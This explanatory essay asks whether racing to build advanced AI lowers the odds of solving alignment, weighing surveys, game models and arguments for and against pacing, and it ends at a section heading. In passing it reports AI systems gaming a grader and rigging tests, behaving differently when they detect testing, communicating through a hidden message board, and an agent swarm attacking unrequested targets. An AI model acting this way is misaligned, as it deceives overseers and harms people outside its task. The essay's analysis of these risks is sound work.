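# Does racing to build advanced AI lower the odds of solving alignment?

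## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The problem exists because developers don't write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train a large network on huge amounts of data and reinforce the outputs they like. The resulting system does well on its training tasks, but it is much harder to establish why. For example, a coding model that has learned to write working programs looks the same as one that has learned to pass whatever tests it is given, until somebody gives them a task with weak tests. Such a gap between intended and actual goals is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot that answers questions, but it can do real damage in a system that runs code and works for hours without supervision. Misalignment risk is the chance that a capable AI system pursues goals other than the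 intended ones and causes severe harm or escapes human control.

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies compete for customers, capital and researchers, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard noted in September 2026, while the US government treats leadership in AI as a strategic matter in its competition with China. Many of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Some people believe that the first country to build it could dominate all the others, and that belief makes the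 race tenser than ordinary commercial rivalry.

Racing means developing AI faster than one would choose to without rivals, for fear that one of them will get ahead. A company is racing if it wanted another month of checks but skipped it because a competitor was about to launch, even if the company looks slow from outside. Moving fast for other reasons, such as expecting the models to cure diseases, doesn't count as racing.

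How much a developer can do for safety without falling behind depends largely on its lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. The lead matters because of the safety tax (also called the "alignment tax"), which is the extra time, money or computing power that a safe system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. If the safe version of a model takes two months longer to build, a developer with a two-year lead can build it and still be first, but one with a six-week lead can't. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

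### Three things called speed

A good deal of the argument about racing gets muddled because "speed" has three meanings.

Usually it means how fast capabilities rise, or how much more the best model can do this year than last. Much of the current alarm about this concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which speeds up each further round. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says that the fully autonomous form is not happening today but that AI already accelerates parts of its research. Experts disagree about how far this could go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting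 record, put it at 8%, or 18% if AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects. A developer with no rivals could set off the same feedback loop, though it would have less reason to hurry.

Speed can also mean how long a finished model is tested before anyone uses it. Public release is a poor end point for measuring this, since developers use their own models internally first. Finally, speed can refer loosely to the share of staff, computing power and money that goes to safety. That share largely determines whether safety work keeps up with capabilities, and people who say the field is "moving too fast" often mean that safety work isn't keeping up.

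A race can change one of these without changing the others. If a company cuts its testing from eight weeks to two to beat a rival's launch, users get the model six weeks sooner, probably with more undiscovered faults, but the next model's training schedule may not change. If competition draws in so much investment that the company doubles both its capability team and its safety team, capabilities rise faster but the safety share stays the same.

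Slowing down can be just as selective. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. A model acquires its basic abilities in pre-training, so the delay slows the growth of capabilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which raises safety's share of resources. Neither measure lengthens the testing of a finished model. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale internal research, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes will make up for some of the delay.

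### A comparison nobody can run

The claim that racing lowers the odds of solving alignment is a comparison. Take two worlds with the same technology, the same researchers and the same starting knowledge. In one, the leading developer has a rival six weeks behind it. In the other, the nearest rival is two years behind, or a binding agreement has taken the pressure off. The claim says that misalignment risk is higher in the first world:

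P(severe misalignment | rivals close behind) > P(severe misalignment | less pressure)

Written this way, the claim doesn't depend on how large the risk is. It can hold when both probabilities are small and fail when both are close to one. For example, if alignment needs fifty years of work, a developer that takes three years and one that takes five will both fall short. The answer therefore depends heavily on the difficulty regime, meaning whether one assumes that alignment needs little work, a feasible amount, or more than any realistic delay allows. Pressure can make the most difference when the amount is feasible.

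We can't compare the two worlds directly, because we can observe only one. The outcome in question, a lasting loss of control over a very capable system, has not happened, so there are no cases to count. Competitive pressure also never varies by itself. The years of fiercest competition have also had the strongest models and the most money, so comparing them with quieter years would not isolate the effect of pressure. Racing is itself partly hidden, because it depends on what a developer would have done without rivals, and outsiders can only guess at that.

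The evidence is indirect. Theorists use mathematical models of rivals trading speed against caution to work out what follows from assumed payoffs and risks. Experiments give players small versions of the same choice. AI companies' conduct shows what happened to testing and safeguards under pressure, and older industries offer cases in which competition and safety conflicted. Researchers can also study whether the designs that competition favours are harder to oversee. Much of that work concerns the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and its monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what the model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Each kind of evidence covers one causal link, such as from pressure to shorter tests or from shorter tests to missed faults. Combining the links into an estimate of misalignment risk takes judgement.

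In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts from 37 countries for that judgement directly. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that competitive dynamics was among the five risks rated most severe. It was not among the five whose chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 stayed above 10% after the study allowed for cost-effective countermeasures. I would not put much weight on this as evidence that the risk is grave but treatable, since the study's definition of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion and large-scale damage to privacy.

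### Danger by the month and danger by the step

Whether going slower is safer depends on the kind of risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a model of a given capability is in use, because every month brings new chances for it to do something harmful. A step risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Training a stronger model and switching it on for the first time carries a step risk because the model may have abilities that nobody has dealt with before. Spreading the training over ten months instead of five does not, by itself, reduce that risk.

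Delaying the move to a stronger model prolongs the risk from the present one, but it also gives time to make the move safer. Suppose, using assumed numbers, that operating the present model carries a 0.1% chance of disaster per month and that moving to a stronger model carries a 3% chance. Waiting six months adds about 0.6% from the present model, so if nobody uses the time well, the total risk rises from 3% to about 3.6%. If six months of safety work cut the risk of the move to 2%, the total falls to about 2.6%. The delay reduces total risk only if the work brings the risk of the move below roughly 2.4%.

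This slightly overstates the case for haste, because the stronger model has its own monthly hazard, perhaps a higher one, and starting earlier means more months of it. But a delay still has to reduce the risk of the step by more than the risk it adds in the meantime. Whether it can do so depends partly on how much of alignment research is serial work, which is limited by calendar time because its tasks must be done in sequence and more workers can't shorten it. A developer in a hurry could in principle speed up the rest by hiring more people.

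### Where opinion stands

People hold three positions on these questions. Those who think racing lowers the odds argue that fear of rivals leads developers to spend less on safety and build the next model before they understand the last one. Others think speed matters little or even helps, because researchers can learn much of what they need to know about aligning capable systems only by working with them. A third group argues that slowing down is not enough, because extra months help little unless researchers have methods that work and rivals slow down too.

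AI researchers are split on the pace they want. The best evidence comes from a survey that Katja Grace's research project has run since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which the project conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, gives the details. The project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. Asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

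The share of respondents who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% after 2023, but the total share who wanted slower progress hardly grew from about 35%. Over the same period, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10%. Greater worry evidently did not lead to a general wish to slow down. Respondents agreed far more about resources, with 72% favouring more safety research. If that figure and the current share wanting slower progress both hold for the whole sample, at least 38% of respondents want more safety research without wanting slower progress. This view is coherent if one distinguishes between the meanings of speed.

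The survey provides only limited evidence about racing. In 2023, respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the different rounds as very similar. If the wording stayed the same, respondents were judging a world in which all projects speed up or slow down together, without rivalry. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the project drew its list from. The answers also predate all developments in 2025 and 2026.

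A more recent but weaker poll points towards slowing. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter preferred the current pace. The participants had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if the sample were random, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of nine or ten points. The poll also asked only about the most powerful models, and it took place weeks after an Anthropic scientist, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned, warning that the companies might not be able to control what they were building. The gap between the two surveys is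 therefore weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

Support for pacing AI development has grown among the companies. Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Business Standard counts Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among his supporters. With the November delay, Amodei published a second essay, which asks for US legislation. Within hours, UA.News reports, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid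 slowdown calls, group says* (2026) relayed a group's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Donald Trump insists that the United States is ahead and will stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that Washington should avoid provoking it into a race.

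## The case that racing lowers the odds

Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, made a fuller case against racing a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue against the view that a state, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI first out of self-interest. They grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who that is, and that other states are racing or soon will be. They still oppose racing because a racer gives up some safety for speed. Much of the paper is about dangers other than misalignment, such as preventive war and the misuse of an AGI that does exactly what its owners want, but they also argue that a race undermines alignment research.

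Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the dispute as a game with two players. In their opponents' version, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the added risk of catastrophe lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. But only the order of the payoffs matters, and 1 is still more than 0, so each side still does better by racing. To remove the incentive, a mutual race would have to be worse than losing to a lone racer. They mention that it might be, since extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, but they set this aside and argue instead that a state can influence whether its rival races.

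In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies described a similar problem in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that it could be slowed if necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is narrower than asking for a slowdown, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the employees wanted the US government to slow AI down.

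The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the letter's signatories. It also quotes some who disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is decent evidence that many insiders feel a pressure they can't resist alone, but weaker evidence about how that pressure affects alignment, because the signatories selected themselves and don't spell out a mechanism. Five mechanisms are plausible, and each depends on its own assumptions.

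### Less testing before release

When a rival is about to launch, a developer loses customers and attention with each extra week of testing, so it might stop after two weeks instead of eight. Stopping early raises misalignment risk only if the six skipped weeks would have exposed a dangerous fault and the developer would then have repaired the model or held it back.

The argument assumes that longer tests find the faults that matter, which is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass eight weeks of testing as easily as two. The argument would also fail if testers caught nearly all serious faults in the first few days. Some of the danger also comes before release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was still evaluating one of the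 models that broke into Hugging Face, so a later launch would not have helped in that case.

A race can also make tests less useful even if it doesn't shorten them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that safe development requires safety progress, risk evaluation and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build on his model, which compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Evaluation shows when the developer is about to exceed the safe level. If competition has taken away the option of stopping, the developer carries on even after learning that its model is dangerous. A rule that forced every developer to hold back a model that failed its tests would prevent this, even with rivals close behind.

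### Cutting the safety tax

A developer that spends time and resources on safety loses ground to one that doesn't. Cautious developers must then either become less cautious or fall behind. Either way, the leading model is more likely to come from a developer that skimped on safety. Rendall and colleagues add that rivals disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

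The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes OpenAI's Shantanu Jain, who commented on the July letter that, by default, it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to accelerate as hard as they can, even if humanity would be better off with advanced AI arriving more slowly. A developer gets the whole benefit of being first, while most of the harm from losing control of a system would fall on other people.

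This argument assumes that the safety tax is large enough to affect who wins, which may not be true. Customers want a coding agent that fixes the bug, and they'll leave one that only rigs the tests, so some alignment work pays for itself. Anthropic has relied heavily on this idea, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because safety sells. If alignment work always made models more useful, competition would push developers to do more of it.

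I doubt that pressure from customers covers the most worrying cases, because customers can reward only what they notice. They soon notice and object to a model that rigs tests, but a model that would misbehave only if it had far more power looks exactly like a safe one. A developer that spends a year ruling out that possibility has nothing extra to show customers at launch.

### Research that takes calendar time

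Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if racing made AI development twice as fast. Each generation of models would stay at the frontier for half as long, so researchers would have half as long to use it for safety research before a stronger one replaced it. They would make less progress at every level of capability, and therefore less in total before models reached dangerous levels.

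The calculation holds only if some of the work is serial. Otherwise, a lab could make up for a shorter schedule by hiring more people, since twenty researchers working for six months put in as many hours as ten working for a year. Suppose that understanding a certain kind of deception takes five two-month experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. A team with twelve months can finish all five, but a team with six months can finish only three, however many people it hires.

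The whole argument depends on this premise, which the paper doesn't defend separately. The premise would be false if most alignment research could be split neatly into tasks that people or AI systems could do in parallel. It would matter less if old models remained good stand-ins for new ones, since researchers could keep studying a model after its successor was released. Even if both objections are right, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a second argument, that fierce competition draws people and AI labour away from safety and into capabilities, so the extra ten researchers may never arrive.

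### Failures faster than lessons

Engineers learn from accidents, but this takes time. They have to notice the failure, find its cause, change how they train or supervise their models, and check that the change worked. If a more capable model arrives before they finish, it may have the same fault and be able to do more damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies this reasoning to the Hugging Face attack. He says a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring its performance. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and he doesn't show how he arrived at it.

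The attack gives a rough idea of how long the steps take. OpenAI disclosed it in the second half of July and took about five weeks to produce a public account, a technical report dated 26 August that Rendall and colleagues cite. It took longer to notice the problem. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months during training, and that OpenAI found this out only after the attack.

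The argument works only if faults carry over from one generation of models to the next. If each generation failed in entirely new ways, developers would gain little by waiting to learn from the last one. If nobody was looking for the message board, a slower training schedule would only have left it unnoticed for longer. More time helps with this kind of failure only if the developer uses some of it to look for such failures.

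### Secrecy

Racing gives companies and states a reason to hide what they know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a developer will keep its research ideas from competitors, and that this secrecy conflicts with the openness public debate requires. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Racing can also keep safety findings from spreading. Suppose a company discovers that one of its training methods teaches models to cheat. Publishing the discovery would warn everyone else, but it would also reveal something about how the company trains its models. If the company keeps quiet, each rival has to make the same mistake for itself. This argument assumes that a company can't share the warning without giving away the method. Sometimes it clearly can, since OpenAI published a technical report on its worst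 incident and Anthropic has written publicly about incidents of its own. Still, we can't infer much from published incidents about what companies learn and don't publish.

Secrecy also seems to be the easiest part of the problem to address without slowing anyone down. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can report incidents and check training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this.

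### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei still thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for a pause, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Extra time would therefore be more useful now, but there is less of it because AI has started to speed up its own development, by his account since roughly the summer of 2026.

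Amodei may have had another reason. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads Amodei's previous essay, from earlier in 2026, as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Better models don't remove that objection, which doesn't depend on whether the extra time would be useful. Coordination might, and two of the three steps in the September plan are about coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. The remaining step is the embedded evaluators, who would verify that companies keep their agreements.

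The reasoning about bacteria could be used to postpone a slowdown forever. If the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from, somebody in 2029 might say the same about those of 2026. Amodei's argument requires that current models be advanced enough to show the relevant faults but still too weak for those faults to be catastrophic. The Hugging Face attack fits that description quite well, but it doesn't show how long the description will remain true.

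His central claim is that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. He doesn't say by how much. If the critical level arrived with the botnet he expects in 6 to 12 months, a link he doesn't make himself, one or two extra years would make the available time two to five times as long. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants the time for: better-run operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). His claim also assumes that developers' choices determine much of the risk. He defends that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster.

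Some people want more time for reasons other than alignment. Gold reports that Sam Altman said on a podcast in July that pacing might be necessary to let society "harden around these new capability levels". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that laws and institutions can adapt only so fast. Both may be right, but this extra time improves the odds of solving alignment only if it leads to rules that change how companies build their models.

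### Who gains from slowing down

The companies warning about the race may have commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has described a potential market of $30 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes a similar tension at Elon Musk's xAI, which has raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. Chinese commentators see a national motive as well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

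The charge has some force. An industry-wide speed limit could suit the leading company because it might preserve the current ranking, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing won't sacrifice "commercial advantage". That is a good reason not to let the companies write the limit or judge whether they have kept to it. Karpf is particularly scathing about the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he replies that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei does ask governments to require evaluators at the other companies, but Anthropic's own commitment is voluntary.

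Self-interest explains the July letter less well, since its signatories include senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind, who would gain little from freezing Anthropic's lead. Self-interest also has no bearing on whether the five mechanisms are real, such as whether alignment research is serial or whether faults carry over between models. Commercial motives can also lead people to argue for racing. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in light regulation.

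Karpf himself accepts that commercial racing makes the risks worse. His sharpest complaint is that Amodei is very concerned about them, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. That counts against trusting Amodei to slow down. But if a chief executive who believes the danger is serious still won't postpone raising money, competitive pressure is probably about as strong as the people worried about racing think.

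## The case that speed matters little or helps

Strong competitive pressure isn't necessarily bad for alignment, because its effect depends heavily on what developers have to do to win. There are four arguments that racing helps alignment or that slowing down would do little for it. They come from different people, and not all of them are compatible.

### Unaligned products don't sell

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, warned people who want to win the race to AGI that they might build it and then be unable to use it because they couldn't align it. He didn't ask them to slow down. He argued that no company could use a much stronger model across the economy if it couldn't reliably stop the model from breaking the law, so solving alignment could be worth a lot of money and help the United States beat China.

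He expected alignment to become the bottleneck because developers' methods relied on people judging what a model does. People can tell when an answer is rude, but they can't judge 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated for them to follow.

Aschenbrenner's argument relied even more on public reaction than on customers. In February 2020 he and many others despaired that society was ignoring covid, and a few weeks later America locked down. He predicted a similar shift in attitudes to AI, with journalists, employees, company boards and security officials demanding proof that a system was safe. He conceded that the reaction would probably be clumsy, but it could easily be too cautious, which would make a convincing solution to alignment even more valuable.

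All this works only if buyers and officials can tell an aligned system from an unaligned one before it does serious damage. Sometimes they can. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes customers getting upset about unreliable models and a chief executive promising on a Sunday to start on fixes that day. Once one company finds a fix, its competitors are under pressure to find one too. But this pressure applies only to failures that customers notice, and good behaviour in use is weak evidence that a model is aligned. A reader of Decker, an economics blogger, points out that when developers train a model to behave well, even they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it what they expect to see.

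A company can also benefit from a model without selling it. According to IFP, a US think tank, leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve the public. When a model helps build its own successor, no customer is involved, so pressure from buyers is weakest in the work that raises the most concern about recursive self-improvement.

Aschenbrenner also complained that the field was badly off track on aligning superhuman systems. So even by his own account, the commercial incentive wasn't enough in 2023. He could reply that the incentive would become stronger as models approached AGI, but developers would then have to do the alignment work late and in a hurry.

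### Learning from the strongest models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's calculation focuses on how faster development leaves less time to study each generation of models, but it also gives researchers new models to study. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so engineers have to observe what it does, correct it and try again. She argued that a pause would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

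Belrose cites the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as historical evidence. Alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little and left behind some misleading ideas. Progress came with large language models. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. The method made models better behaved and more useful. She thinks this shows how hard it is to advance alignment without also advancing capabilities.

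She was also optimistic for a more general reason, which was that researchers can read and change every part of an artificial network, unlike a brain. Training adjusts the whole network towards better-rated answers, and a secret plan to kill people doesn't improve the answers, so she expected training to weaken it. If she is right, alignment may be easy enough that speed matters little. One commenter replied to her post that planning and gathering knowledge do improve ratings, and that a model which learned to do them might also come to value power. The commenter thought this unlikely, but doubted that existing tools could distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in familiar settings.

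Even if researchers need stronger models, they may not need them quickly. Suppose they learn ten useful things as soon as they get a new model and one more for each month they study it. They would learn 16 things per model if a new one arrived every six months, and 22 if one arrived every twelve. If further study taught them nothing, they would learn ten either way and the pace wouldn't matter. Slower progress would do harm only if a longer wait made them learn less from each model.

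A complete halt differs from pacing because researchers would never learn the next ten lessons. Belrose was writing about a halt, and her argument is much stronger against a halt than against pacing. A commenter under her post pointed out that her claim about larger models implies that any slowdown is bad, even one that governments carry out well.

Even in 2023, people disagreed about how much researchers could learn from existing models. *We're not ready*, an essay from the same debate, argued that they could already learn "a huge amount" and that a modestly larger model might be catastrophically dangerous. Amodei's later comparison with bacteria puts his view of that period closer to Belrose's, although he now draws the opposite conclusion about pace.

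The Hugging Face attack supports part of each view. Stronger models exposed a new kind of failure, since researchers could hardly have used GPT-4 to study a swarm of agents breaking into another company. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was. If alignment was already going that well, developers should have had less trouble with later models.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument against holding back progress. He worried that avoiding reinforcement learning from human feedback would leave people underestimating AI for longer and lead to faster change later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, quotes him and replies that early progress compounds, so a small speedup now brings the deadline for solving alignment much closer.

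How much sooner a push on capabilities brings advanced AI depends on whether the gain is one-off or lasting. If capabilities double every six months, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later level forward by about 25 days, whereas a lasting 10% increase in the growth rate shortens a ten-year wait by about 11 months. Conjecture is more persuasive in its other point, that many researchers who each excuse a small acceleration can together cause a large one.

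Belrose thought almost all the catastrophic risk came from abrupt jumps in capability, which would leave no time to correct mistakes. She also thought a pause could cause such a jump if chips kept improving in the meantime. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. In 2026, however, the most likely source of a jump is AI that speeds up its own development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model is used to help build the next one. Someone who shares Belrose's fear of jumps could support that requirement and still oppose a pause.

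### Getting ahead in order to slow down

Speed could help safety if a developer gets far enough ahead that it can later slow down for safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this slowdown "burning a lead." One cautious developer can do it alone, without a treaty or trust in its rivals.

The clearest recent version of this argument is in IFP's August 2026 report on automated AI research. IFP argues that a longer US lead over China could let American companies move computing power from automated AI research to alignment and security. It estimates the current lead at about eight months and attributes it to roughly ten times as much computing power. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones could add about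 seven more, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, IFP thinks, the lead might exceed two years.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months, to keep the race from being close. It accepts that a close race leads companies to skimp on safety checks, and adds that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Both proposals lengthen the lead mostly by slowing China down, which is easier to defend than speeding up the leader. Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and its follower in 32. The leader can stop just short of that level and work on safety for eight months before the follower arrives. If it speeds up and gets there in 18 months, and the follower's schedule stays the same, it has 14 months for that work. Speeding up gives the leader six more months with models close to the dangerous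 level, but the follower still arrives in month 32, so the total time available is the same.

Those months could be worth having if Belrose is right about where researchers learn most. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the reasons people give for moving fast: if safety work goes best just before the risky system, developers should get as close to that system as possible, then stop. But if the follower copies the leader and stays eight months behind, it now arrives in month 26, and the sprint has removed six months of safety work. Carlsmith adds that when everyone is racing for a lead they can use up, nobody may get much of one.

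The developer must also choose to stop, and some evidence suggests that a developer will. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The newsletter doubts that outsiders can check the company's latest delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training. It accepts that some delay probably did occur, since Anthropic had also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

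Anthropic has also moved the other way. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that in late February the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. A developer that plans to use its lead to slow down for safety can change its mind after it has already raced.

A bigger difficulty is that a country's lead doesn't belong to any one company. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in a November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that stopped for six months might stay ahead of China but would probably fall behind its American rivals. To use the national lead to slow down, the American companies would have to do so together, by agreement or because the government made them. Carlsmith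 is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic overall.

### The race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei says a "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee AI better if companies share detailed analyses of its risks. This approach is easy to confuse with the plan to get ahead and then slow down, but Amodei says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

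Recruitment is his best example. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media apply similar pressure.

This avoids part of the problem with relying on customers. A researcher choosing an employer can ask how a company trains its models and who can stop a launch, questions that someone buying a coding assistant is unlikely to ask. AI companies also badly want good researchers, so they have a reason to listen to them even about practices that add nothing to the product.

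Rivals still have to be able to see the practice and copy it without giving up much. Publishing a risk report probably qualifies, but leaving a finished model unused for six months may not, since any company that copied it would lose much of its lead. Amodei doesn't say what X is, so readers can't tell which kind of practice has spread. He is also describing the success of his own strategy. Mowshowitz, who likes the recruitment story, worries that candidates may cite X because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false idea of what researchers care about.

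Amodei concedes that the race to the top has a drawback. The strategy works better for the leading company because it has more influence over the others, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader that persuades rivals to adopt its tests may also prompt them to train their next models sooner. Whether the strategy lowers misalignment risk depends on how much protection the copied practices give and how much time the acceleration takes away. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either.

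Mowshowitz thinks it is a poor trade because Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can still run the race to the top, though less forcefully, when it isn't in the lead. A company in second place could publish its safety methods and recruit on its principles while doing less to push the frontier forward. Amodei's case for staying in front therefore depends on the extra influence outweighing the extra speed.

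## The case that slowing is not enough

Amodei and Belrose disagree about pace, but both think developers can align much stronger models by improving the methods they already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree with both of them. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's will wipe out humanity, and they want a worldwide halt. On this view, racing hardly lowers the odds of solving alignment, because the odds are already close to zero.

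A review on the legal and security site Lawfare calls the thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last matters most for the question of pace, because researchers can practise only on systems built before that one.

### Ten dollars and a billion

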